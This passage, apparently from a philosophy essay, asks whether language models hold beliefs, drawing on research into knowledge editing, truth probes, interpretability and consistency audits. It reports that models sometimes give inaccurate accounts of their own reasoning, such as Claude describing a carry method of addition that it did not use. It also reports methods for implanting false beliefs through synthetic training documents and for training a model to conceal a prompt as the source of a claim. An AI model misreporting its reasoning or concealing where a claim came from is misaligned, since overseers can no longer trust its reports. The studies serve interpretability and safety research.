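*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that a fact can be edited successfully in a different layer from the one where causal tracing locates it. The paper tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, had answered correctly. Researchers normally edited this model at layer 6, but tracing located many of the facts elsewhere, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Editing layer 6 still achieved, on average, 99 per cent of the largest possible increase in the probability of the new answer. If edits worked by rewriting a record, they should work best in the layer where tracing finds the fact.

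At layer 6, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers there was almost no relationship. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Hase and colleagues then designed an editing task closely resembling tracing, in which they added noise to the subject and tried to make the model give the right answer anyway. Tracing helped predict success on this task, but it was still better to ignore the tracing results and edit an early-to-middle layer.

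A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough contribution from one layer can outweigh what the others add. The edit would then override the model's original answer without changing whatever produced it. This removes much of the support that successful edits seemed to give Presence, but it does not refute Presence, because the original fact may still be stored somewhere, perhaps in several layers. It is a bigger problem for using edits to settle Specificity, because an edit can change the answer without revealing which record, if any, the model had been using.

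Hase and colleagues got similar results with other models, datasets and editing methods. But the older view is still common. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes editing methods as finding where a fact is stored and overwriting it.

### Facts that work in one direction

Chalmers mentions that the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". This is because the edit attaches the new value to the key that the model produces when it reads the Eiffel Tower's name, and a sentence that mentions only Rome does not produce that key. The edits also seem tied to particular words, since the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" separately.

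Facts that models learn in ordinary training can have the same limitation, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues called the *reversal curse* in 2023. They found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could usually name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. Models that learned sentences about invented people in one order also could not answer questions in the other order, but they could use a sentence in either direction when it was in the context.

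This counts against Kinematics for facts in the weights. *Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother* is one proposition, whichever name comes first, and a thinker with a record of it in Fodor's belief box should be able to use it starting from either name. A representationalist could answer that the record exists but is indexed under "Tom Cruise", and that people similarly find the alphabet far harder to recite backwards than forwards. That answer is consistent with Presence, but such a record would be much less useful in reasoning than a belief is meant to be.

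Berglund's figures are for an old model. A newer one that reasons in writing before it answers could identify an actor from his mother's name by listing famous actors and recalling the mother of each, even if its weights still held the fact in only one direction. The problem hardly arises for facts about Canberra, because ordinary texts mention Australia and its capital in both orders.

Edits also often fail to change what follows from a fact. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEdit, a much newer editing method, on Llama 3.3 70B. It often changed one aspect of a fact without changing the rest, and the models rarely used the new fact in related tasks. Making more edits per fact did not reliably help. The test put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because the method replaces one short phrase with another and the researchers had to cut the stories they wanted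 to implant into single sentences. Still, a method that changes a direct answer and little else has not given the model a record that satisfies Kinematics.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with training. They had another language model write tens of thousands of documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and academic papers, all of which took a false fact for granted. They then trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One of the facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. (The usual temperature is 350 °F.)

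They did this for 24 false facts of four kinds. The first kind concerned events after the model's original training, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. The second were false but conceivable reports of earlier events. The third were technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The fourth contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square.

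The researchers first tested how widely the models used these facts. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run. A second language model classified each answer as fitting the false fact or the true one. The trained models usually relied on the false facts, except for some of the most absurd ones. The model with the wrong law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

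The models also usually kept the false facts when challenged. Telling a model that its training had included something false and asking it to reason from first principles lowered its agreement with the false fact only slightly. Most models still maintained the false fact through a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions. A reasoning model that wrote up to 1,200 tokens before answering did not consistently abandon it either. Models given the false fact only in a persuasive prompt also used it in related tasks, but they often gave it up when challenged.

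This is better evidence for Kinematics than the Eiffel Tower edit, because one false fact affected code, advice and calculations. But the models may not have derived all this from a single record. Each set of documents described a world in which the fact was true, including some of its consequences, so a model might have learned many of these separately. Slocum and colleagues also found that models trained on the same number of paraphrases of one text, instead of varied documents, did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Lack of variety may explain why the false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu taught by repetition had so little influence in their game.

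The results fit Discreteness less well. The model with the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called the law false when asked to find mistakes in a text that stated it. This could be a case of conflicting records, like Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street, or of Schwitzgebel's in-between believing. Models typically began to accept the false facts somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 training documents, and acceptance of the absurd ones kept rising after that. But the experiment covered only four amounts of training, so a model could have acquired a particular fact suddenly between two of them.

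Finally, they trained a probe on models' activations for ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted facts. For most facts, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. It did the same for models that were given the false fact only in a prompt, even though those models often abandoned it when challenged. This kind of probe therefore seems to detect what a model is treating as true at the moment, whether or not the model would continue to do so.

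A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted together. The researchers trained a probe specifically to tell false statements from true ones, each time leaving out one topic and testing the probe on it. The probe caught most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training and three of the five about earlier events. It may have flagged some facts that the model believed, because it relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise. It also relied on activity associated with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests that the model may have represented some of the facts more like suppositions than beliefs.

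### False facts in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the same effect without training a new model for each fact. They trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts, and put the relevant fact in a labelled slot at the start of each document. They then filled the slot with facts that were not in the training data and asked the model about them.

They counted an answer as a success if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. The original model succeeded 9 per cent of the time on simple questions. When it went along with a false fact, it almost always attributed it to the prompt. After training on 100 facts the rate was 65 per cent, and after 10,000 it was 86 per cent. The trained model invented supporting evidence and dismissed the true fact as out of date. But it gave in more easily when challenged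 than models trained on a single false fact.

The researchers also used a tool called a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle of a model into the words they would make it more likely to produce. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up strongly around a false fact from the slot. In the trained model, they came up no more than they did around true facts. (The researchers trained some versions further to stop them mentioning the slot, which makes their answers harder to trust, but this result did not depend on that.)

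Presence holds here in an unusual way, because the sentence with exactly the right content is in the context. The weights give the model only a general tendency to treat whatever fills the slot in the prompt as known. If the model believes the fact, the belief begins when someone writes the prompt and ends with the conversation. Someone who saw only the answers might easily think the model had learned the fact in training.

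### Looking for truth in activations

An activation probe for truth usually has a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a number set in training, adds up the results, and labels the sentence true if the total is above a threshold. The trained numbers define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe works, the model's activations for true sentences tend to lie further along that direction than its activations for false ones.

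In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that were accurate on simple sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) report in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that when they added negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences.

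A probe can work well on sentences without "not" and still fail on sentences with it. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. Suppose the probe's total is gt + pts, where g measures how much it picks up truth in general and p how much it picks up a signal that matches truth in sentences without "not" and reverses in sentences with it. For sentences without "not", the total is (g + p)t, and the probe does well. For negated sentences, the total is (g − p)t. If g and p are equal, that total is always zero, and the probe can only guess.

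Bürger and colleagues later found two directions of this kind in language models. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that one tracks truth across new topics, while the other depends on whether a sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on sentences without "not" cannot tell them apart. The early failures therefore look more like a fault in the probes than evidence that models do not represent truth. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had also found clearer truth directions in larger models.

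Probes can also fail by finding the wrong property. Collin Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labels, requiring mainly that it give consistent answers to a sentence and its negation. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many properties would meet this requirement. If most Westerners believe that Canberra is Australia's capital, they don't believe that it isn't, so a probe for *what most Westerners believe* would be as consistent as a probe for truth.

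### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for counting something in a model's activations as a belief. A model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires that the probe's readings be mostly true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know the facts, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. *Coherence* requires that the readings be consistent with each other. If the probe finds that a model believes Canberra is the capital, it should also find that the model disbelieves "Canberra is not the capital". Rephrasing a sentence without changing its meaning should not change the reading.

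*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading beliefs work for cities, arithmetic and every other subject. This requirement fits Fodor's picture well, though it matches none of Schwitzgebel's four theses. A single truth direction would do part of the belief box's job by marking which of the propositions a model represents it also takes to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein want uniformity because without it, nobody could read a model's beliefs on subjects where the right answer is unknown.

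*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its output, as it should rely on a belief. Marks and Tegmark asked models whether statements were true and found that altering the activations along the truth direction they had identified changed the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, in which a model is told that it is raining and has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If a researcher shifts its representation of *umbrellas keep people dry* towards falsity, it should choose the newspaper. That result would show that the representation serves as a premise in a decision, as Kinematics requires, and doesn't only affect the model's answers about what is true. If the same shift also left related propositions unchanged, the result would support Specificity too.

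The evidence is mixed, and Friedman and Duede report no consensus on whether language models meet the four criteria. They consider the recent work promising for accuracy and uniformity, but say that philosophers still dispute whether it establishes use. Some of the best evidence for use is that Mendozza and Søgaard changed what models did as well as what they said was true. Even if models met all four criteria, that would concern only occurrent judgements, because a direction of truth could be a fixed feature of how a model works without any particular proposition being stored along it.

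Friedman and Duede also suggest that probes may be finding *acceptance* instead of belief. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent and argue consistently from that premise without believing it. Acceptance changes with what is at stake, whereas belief should change mainly with the evidence. The models that had received a false fact in a persuasive prompt look like examples of acceptance. They reasoned from it, and the probe classified it as true, but they often dropped it when someone argued against it. To tell belief from acceptance, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately, see which of them changes the probe's readings, and observe the model's conduct as well as its activations.

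### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers hopes that researchers will eventually combine such methods to do thought logging, which means keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include that it has the goal of winning, is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move wins, and so adopts the goal of making that move. An ideal log would also include the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

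A complete log would be impossible for a system that tacitly believes everything that follows quickly from what it has stored. Chalmers suggests listing only occurrent attitudes, or only those that matter for some purpose. A log could also list only stored records and leave readers to work out the rest, but this requires the system to have such records.

Current tools are better at finding concepts than propositions. Researchers at Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder to break Claude 3 Sonnet's activations into millions of features. One of these was active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Just over half of London's boroughs seemed to have features of their own. A reader could not tell from a list of such features which city a model took to be a country's capital.

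In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues came closer to reading propositions. When a model reads "Bob lives in Peru and Alice lives in Laos", it adds something like a tag to its representation of each name and country. Bob and Peru get matching tags, and so do Alice and Laos. One probe finds the names, another finds the countries, and a third matches the tags, so together they can list who lives where.

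Tsvetkov argues in *Can We Interpret Artificial Neural Networks As Having Beliefs and Desires?* that this is not enough to show that the model represents propositions. Putting the same label on two files does not merge them, and she thinks the model may have only labelled concepts, which the probes assemble into propositions from outside. She would want to find a mechanism in the model that combines *Bob*, *lives in* and *Peru* into a single representation.

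This seems too strict about the form a stored proposition can take. A database may keep names in one table and countries in another, connected by matching ID numbers, and still store the information that Bob lives in Peru. The important question is whether the model uses the tags to answer questions, which researchers can test by swapping them and asking where Bob lives. Tsvetkov has a better point about the relation. The tags connect Bob with Peru but don't specify that he *lives* there. If Bob lives in Peru and was born in Laos, the model needs some way to keep the two connections apart. Until researchers find it, the tags support something weaker than Presence. They also concern a sentence the model has just read, so they are evidence about how it represents its context, not about what it has stored in its weights.

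A second objection to thought logging applies even if a model represents propositions. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, revives an argument from the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson. Even if interpretationism is right, several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of a system. A thought log would then depend partly on its writer's choices.

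Suppose a language agent books a flight to Sydney for a traveller who asked to see the capital. One log attributes to the agent a belief that Sydney was the capital and a desire to carry out the request. Another attributes to it a belief that Canberra was the capital and a desire to save money, and records that flights to Sydney were cheaper. The booking is consistent with both logs. A researcher could easily resolve this case by changing the prices and having the agent book again, or by using a probe while the agent is choosing. According to the abstract, some disagreements would remain after every such test.

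They might, but only some of them would matter. The two logs of the Sydney booking lead to different predictions about the agent's next trip, so someone who relies on the agent needs to know which is right. The case of the model that suggested two days for Canberra is different. The explanation in one log might be that the model thought Canberra had less to see than Sydney, and in another that it thought short trips suited small cities. If researchers altered each representation in turn and could never change the suggestion through one without also changing it through the other, there would be no fact about which thought had led to the suggestion, and Specificity would be false in this case.

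## Answers put together at the moment of asking

A model that suggests two days for Canberra may have had no opinion about the length of the visit until the traveller asked, in which case it assembled its answer. A person or model *assembles* an answer when the question helps to cause a state with that content, and no such state existed in them before the question. A "state" here means a representation, either a stored record or a passing pattern of activity. Being ready to give the answer does not count as a state, because otherwise nobody could assemble an answer that they were able to give.

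Suppose a friend asks Nadia what the capital of Australia is. She learned this at school, so she retrieves the answer from memory. Then the friend asks whether she would enjoy living in Canberra. She has never thought about it, so she assembles an answer by considering the cold winters, the distance from the sea and a cousin who lives there, and says that she probably would. Finally, the friend asks whether the number of coins in his pocket is odd or even, and she says "odd". This answer is also new, but it is a guess, because nothing she knows favours "odd" and she does not take it to be true.

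Quick derivation is harder to separate from assembly. In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) says that most adults would immediately agree that there are no bicycles on the moon, though few have considered the matter. They can derive this answer from what they know about the moon and astronauts, but they also assemble it, because they had no representation of that proposition before. An answer can be both, since "derived" describes how it relates to what someone had stored and "assembled" describes when a state with its content began. A representationalist who accepts tacit beliefs can say that people believed all along that the moon has no bicycles and still agree that the representation is new.

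It matters more whether anything had settled the answer beforehand. What people know about the moon settles the question about bicycles, so they will give the same answer however anyone asks. But nothing Nadia knew settled whether she would enjoy Canberra, so she might have said no if her friend had just been talking about beaches.

On Chalmers's proposal about weights and activations, an assembled answer would appear in the activations without any counterpart in the weights. His example of an occurrent judgement, that France has won more medals than Australia, could easily be of this kind, since someone might form it while reading a medal table. It is much harder to show that nothing with the same content was there before a question than to show that the question caused some state.

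### Looking at the world to find out what one believes

In 1982, the philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that people report their beliefs by thinking about the world rather than examining their own minds. When asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?", they think about armies and alliances, just as they would if asked "Will there be a third world war?" Philosophers call beliefs *transparent* because people seem to look through them at the world.

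As *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* notes, Evans did not explain what a person does after concluding that there will be a war. Gertler discusses a rule that Alex Byrne proposed to fill this gap: "If p, believe that you believe that p." To follow it, people try to find out whether p is true, and if they conclude that it is, they judge that they believe it. This works very reliably, because anyone who has just concluded that p does believe it at that moment.

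Gertler objects that the rule can create the belief it reports. Someone with no idea about the weather might be asked, "Do you believe it is raining?", look out of the window, see rain and truthfully say yes. But they had no such belief when they heard the question. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. You get a true answer, but you don't learn whether they were wiggling before you tried.

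People can partly avoid this by not gathering new evidence. If they rely only on what they already know, a quick "yes" will usually reveal something that was true of them before the question. Gertler thinks they are then looking inward after all, at the information in their own minds. The restriction helps less with harder questions, because someone can form a new opinion about a third world war without new evidence, by weighing for the first time several things they have known for years.

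It is also unclear whether a person who answers "yes" is making a judgement about the world or about their own mind. *Two Approaches to Transparency* (2011) argues that philosophers have not distinguished the two well enough. If the judgement is about the world, "yes, I think so" may only be a cautious way of saying that there will be a war.

Researchers who use question probes face the same difficulty. Asking a model "Do you believe that Canberra is the capital of Australia?" probably sets off much the same process as asking "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" Adding "do you believe" doesn't make the question measure what the model had stored.

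### Opinions made for the survey

Survey researchers have long known that people's answers are unstable. Zaller and Feldman's *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992) reports on Americans who answered the same questions in January and June 1980, including whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia and whether the government should provide fewer services. Only 45 to 55 per cent gave the same answer both times, and about 30 per cent could have done so by chance.

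The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on such issues and choose an answer almost at random to be polite. Other researchers replied that people have stable opinions that surveys measure badly. Zaller and Feldman proposed instead that most people have a mixture of *considerations*, which are reasons for favouring one side or the other. In their account, a question brings some of these to mind, especially any that the person has thought about recently, and the person answers by averaging them.

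Suppose someone has six considerations in favour of cutting government services and four against, and in each interview they recall one at random and answer from it. They give the same answer in two interviews with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. For someone with nine considerations in favour and one against, the probability is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The second person looks much more like someone with a stored opinion, although both assemble their answers in the same way.

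In a 1987 study, a teacher told interviewers that the country had an educational crisis and that the government needed to spend more. A month later, the same teacher wanted to cut spending because the government was too big, and did not mention schools. Zaller and Feldman asked some participants to say, before answering, what came to mind. On each of three issues, about three quarters of them showed some sign of ambivalence.

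A Cold War experiment shows how much one question can affect the answer to the next. When interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37 per cent said yes. Interviewers first asked another group whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73 per cent of that group then said yes to admitting communist reporters. The question about American reporters presumably made people think of fairness.

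If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least 36 per cent of people would have given a different answer had the questions come in the other order. The other 64 per cent might have had fixed opinions. Even those whose answers would have changed might have had a stored belief that countries should treat each other's reporters equally, and applied it only when something reminded them of it. So the experiment supports the view that a large minority put their answers together when asked, and it is consistent with their having used stored beliefs to do so.

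Schwarz (2007), in *Attitude Construction*, argues more generally that people form their evaluations when they need them. Context affects people's responses even in very fast tests, which some psychologists had hoped would reveal true attitudes by leaving participants no time to think. In one test, participants reacted more negatively to Black faces shown in front of an urban street than to the same faces shown in front of a church. People also react positively or negatively to objects they have never seen before, which is particularly good evidence for assembly because they could not have stored an opinion of those objects.

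Schwarz also explains why assembled opinions can be stable. People give similar answers at different times if similar information comes to mind, or if different information supports the same answer. They may also remember an opinion they formed earlier and use it to form the next one. A stable answer is therefore not enough to show that someone had stored it.

Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken defend the older view. They accept that every answer reflects the situation as well as the attitude, but think each person has a lasting inner tendency around which the answers vary. Schwarz concedes that no experiment could settle whether people "have" attitudes or construct them, since both theories can account for all the findings. He prefers construction because it relies only on general principles about how people form judgements.

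That argument from simplicity is much weaker for beliefs about facts. These psychologists and political scientists mostly study whether people favour something, which people can often work out from other things they care about. But nobody can work out the name of Australia's capital from general considerations, so people who can name it without help must have learned it and kept it in some form.

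### Chater's flat mind

The behavioural scientist Nick Chater goes further in his book *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). According to Royal Holloway's talk announcement *Professor Nick Chater, University of Warwick*, he argues that hidden mental depths are a myth and that the brain improvises thoughts and motives in the moment. He thinks this explains why political beliefs, preferences and romantic attractions are so often inconsistent. In a passage quoted in Jason Collins's blog post *Nick Chater's The Mind is Flat*, Chater says that nobody has ever been "guided by inner beliefs or desires", any more than anyone has been possessed by evil spirits.

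Zaller and Feldman made a much weaker claim. They denied that most people have ready-made answers to specific survey questions, but their theory depends on people having a stock of considerations.

Blackmore and Troscianko, in their review *Out With Folk Psychology, In With What?* (2019), loved the first part of Chater's book, which argues that people are deluded about their perceptions, emotions and decisions, but were less sure of the rest. The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein, in his review *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), liked the idea that people constantly improvise but objected to the claim that they have no desires, motives or fears.

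Bekinschtein says improvisation appeals to his "jazz heart", but jazz also depends on prior learning, which Chater's conclusion leaves out. A pianist who improvises a solo has usually learned the tune and its chords, and could not have improvised those. Someone who gives her mother's maiden name is not improvising it either. Chater could answer that memory contains only traces of past experience, which the brain interprets afresh each time. But if a trace leads her to the same name on forms, in conversation and in a family tree, it does most of what a stored belief should do. The evidence about unstable opinions is no reason to deny that people have such traces.

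### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Researchers can sometimes watch a model assemble an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

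The model's individual neurons were hard to interpret because most take part in several unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement for parts of the model. The replacement uses 30 million features to approximate the activity of those parts. Many of these features correspond to something people can recognise, such as Texas or the idea of a capital. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin".

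This tracing described the replacement model, so they tested it by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became weaker and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that make the model more likely to name a capital, it named something that was not a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, found using a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

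The swap would not have produced "Sacramento" if the model had only been repeating a memorised sentence about Dallas. At least part of its answer went through an intermediate "Texas" state that appeared after it read the prompt. But the swap worked only because something in the weights already connected California with its capital. The model seems to have assembled the answer from parts that training had stored in some form.

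Assembling answers this way saves a lot of storage. Suppose a model has learned which state each of 1,000 cities is in, and ten facts about each of 50 states. Those 1,500 facts are enough to answer 10,000 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" or "Who is the governor of the state containing Dallas?"

This is an imperfect example of assembly for two reasons. Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a "shortcut" that worked alongside the two steps, so the model may have stored some direct link between Dallas and Austin. And the features stand for concepts, not propositions, so someone who accepts Fodor's account would still need to find the premises. The method also gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes.

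The Dallas answer is also a quick derivation, so anyone who thinks the model believed both facts about Texas can say it tacitly believed the conclusion.

A model can assemble part of an answer well before writing it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to continue a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before Claude began the second line, features for the possible last words "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The researchers then inserted features for a different last word while Claude wrote 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

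The study also suggests why answers assembled in different languages might agree. When Claude gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness, while other features selected the language. A model that answers a question about Canberra in English and then in French could likewise assemble both answers using mostly the same features.

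### Adding 36 and 59

Claude's method of adding two-digit numbers is less familiar. To add 36 and 59, it worked along two paths at once. One path estimated the sum at about 92, and the other determined that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gave 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers found no sign that Claude had used it. They suggest that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them by a separate process.

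Both answers were probably new, but only one was right. Claude's account of its method sounds like a memory of what it had just done, but more likely Claude first produced this plausible account when asked. A model's stated reasons may therefore not have existed before someone asked for them, even when the answer they explain is correct.

Part of the answer in the addition example was also stored, since Claude appeared to have memorised the sums of single digits. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active even when Claude predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two 9s, Claude predicted 1998. The same mechanism therefore contributed to answers about both arithmetic and publication dates, which makes it a causal common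 factor in Davies's sense.

Sometimes a model has no relevant knowledge from which to assemble an answer. Without the usual chat format, Claude completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", although it had no information about anyone of that name. In the chat format, it said that it could not find a record of him. The researchers found features for declining to answer. These seem to be active by default, and familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the features for known answers, Claude named a sport for Batkin apparently at random, and a guess like this can sound as confident as a fact the model has learned.

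### Twenty questions

Ordinary knowledge is a poor test of whether an answer existed before the question, because the model may have learned it in training. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) told a model to secretly choose one number from a list of ten, a choice that could not have been in the training data. A second model then tried to find the number by asking yes-or-no questions. Another version used ten words for things instead of numbers.

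Luo and colleagues wanted to know which item the first model had in mind after every turn, without affecting the game. Each time, they copied the conversation so far and asked the model in the copy for the position of its chosen item on the list, from 0 to 9. The original game then continued without this question or its answer. They calculated a *drift rate*, the number of times the reported choice changed divided by the number of turns:

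| Model choosing the target | Drift rate with numbers | Drift rate with words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| Seed-1.6 with reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 with reasoning | 54% | 27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning | 71% | 33% |

In nearly every game, the reported choice changed at least once. The researchers had removed randomness from the models' answers, except in some of the reasoning models, where this was not possible.

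Luo and colleagues describe these changes as drift in the model's "internal belief state". This suggests that the model switched targets, but it may never have had one. Each probe would then have caused it to choose an item that fitted its answers so far. As with the person trying to wiggle their toes, the test would have created the state it was meant to detect.

A model can play the number game quite well without choosing a number. GPT-4o never contradicted itself, even though its reported number changed in 43 per cent of turns, because its answers only had to be compatible with at least one number on the list. A low drift rate does not show that a model has stored its choice either. A model with a strong bias toward 37 might pick it again every time someone asks.

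The researchers also trained a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, to give steadier answers to the probe. In the most successful version, its drift rate fell from 37 to 14 per cent. But its answers to the other player still contained a contradiction in every game, as they had before, so the training had not given it a number that guided its play.

A choice made during the game could not be in the weights, and the context contained only the instructions, the list, the questions and the answers, so any such choice had to be in the activations. A model could in principle select a number while processing the instructions and use that selection on later turns, but the results suggest that these models rarely did so. If a model has not written a choice into its context, it may not have made one, even when its output confidently states that it has.

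Models can still have stable beliefs about the world. Thousands of texts say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, whereas nothing in training could have specified 35 as GPT-4o's choice in this game. If the researchers had asked for Australia's capital after every turn instead, they would almost certainly have got the same city each time. The models also needed stored knowledge to play, such as whether 35 is odd.

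### Writing the answer down

A model can stick to a choice much more easily if it writes it down. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as hosts of Hangman, in which the host chooses a secret word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, the researchers made several copies of the conversation. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked about one of five candidate words that fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it said yes only to the word it had revealed.

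The models passed in only 2 to 12 per cent of games when the researchers discarded the models' private reasoning after each turn, and in 82 to 98 per cent when the researchers kept it. With a much shorter private note, which they rewrote every turn, the models did about as well, passing in 76 to 100 per cent of games.

Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model cannot reliably keep a secret if its only input is the public conversation. Suppose the player has found that the word ends in "zz", so it could be "jazz" or "fuzz", and now guesses J. The right reply is yes if the model chose "jazz" and no if it chose "fuzz". But the model's input is the same in both cases, so its probability of replying yes is also the same, and it cannot reliably be right in both.

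The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model that always chose "jazz" would stay consistent, because its weights would lead it to the same word every turn. But a model cannot keep a choice that it has not written down and cannot work out again from the conversation.

This may explain why reasoning did not reliably help in the twenty-questions experiment. Luo and colleagues suspect the reasoning models overthought a simple task, but chat systems also often discard a model's reasoning between turns. If that happened here, a model could have written "I choose 35" in its reasoning on the first turn and been unable to see it on the second. Baldelli and colleagues saw similar failures in the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chatbots of late 2025.

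Once a model has written "the secret word is jazz", anyone can read that proposition for as long as the sentence stays in the model's context. Although the model may have assembled the choice on the first turn, it can retrieve it on the second. Similarly, a model with no stored opinion about how long the traveller should stay in Canberra might write "two days is enough" in its reasoning, then use that sentence to choose a hotel and a flight home. Its later answers would agree because they were all based on a sentence it wrote during the conversation. In another conversation, it might write "three days" and be just as consistent.

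A model may not use a sentence even when it is in the context. In a second game, Baldelli and colleagues asked models to play a patient with a secret illness. Qwen3 32B passed in only 16 per cent of games even when it could see all its earlier reasoning. The reasons a model writes can also differ from what produced its answer, as Claude's explanation of its addition shows.

Researchers can test whether a written conclusion affects what a model does next by changing it. They could replace "two days is enough" with "four days is enough" and let the model continue. If it then books four nights and a later flight, the model is using the sentence as a premise, as Kinematics requires of a belief. If it still books two nights, something else determined the length of the trip.

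## How consistency audits work and what they have found

In a consistency audit, researchers ask a model related questions and check whether its answers fit together. They can do this even when they cannot edit the model's written reasoning or read its activations. In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked whether models completed paraphrases of the same fact in the same way, and Peter Hase and colleagues checked whether models' verdicts on logically related sentences were consistent. Audits now also cover probabilities, bets, arguments with a user, and the reasons models give for their choices.

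### What changes between the questions

| What changes | Two prompts | Answers that clash |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" and the same question in French | "Yes"; "non" |
| Logical relation | "Is Canberra the capital?" and "Is the capital on the coast?" | "Yes"; "yes" |
| Format | "How likely is it that Canberra is the capital?" and a bet that wins two dollars if it is and loses one if it is not | "90 per cent"; declines the bet |
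| Pressure | A neutral question, and a request from Sydney's tourist board for a brochure that names the capital | "Canberra"; "Sydney" |
| Stated reasons | "Which of these hotels should I book?" and "What mattered most in your choice?" | The dearer hotel; "the low price" |

Some of these clashes count more strongly against a belief than others. Anyone who believes a proposition and understands two wordings of it should give the same answer to both. But a model that puts the capital on the coast may believe that Canberra is the capital and fail to work out that the capital must be inland. A model that declines the bet may be cautious about gambling, and one that writes "Sydney" for the tourist board may believe the answer is Canberra but be giving the client what it wants. A model can also misdescribe its reasons for choosing a hotel without being wrong about either hotel.

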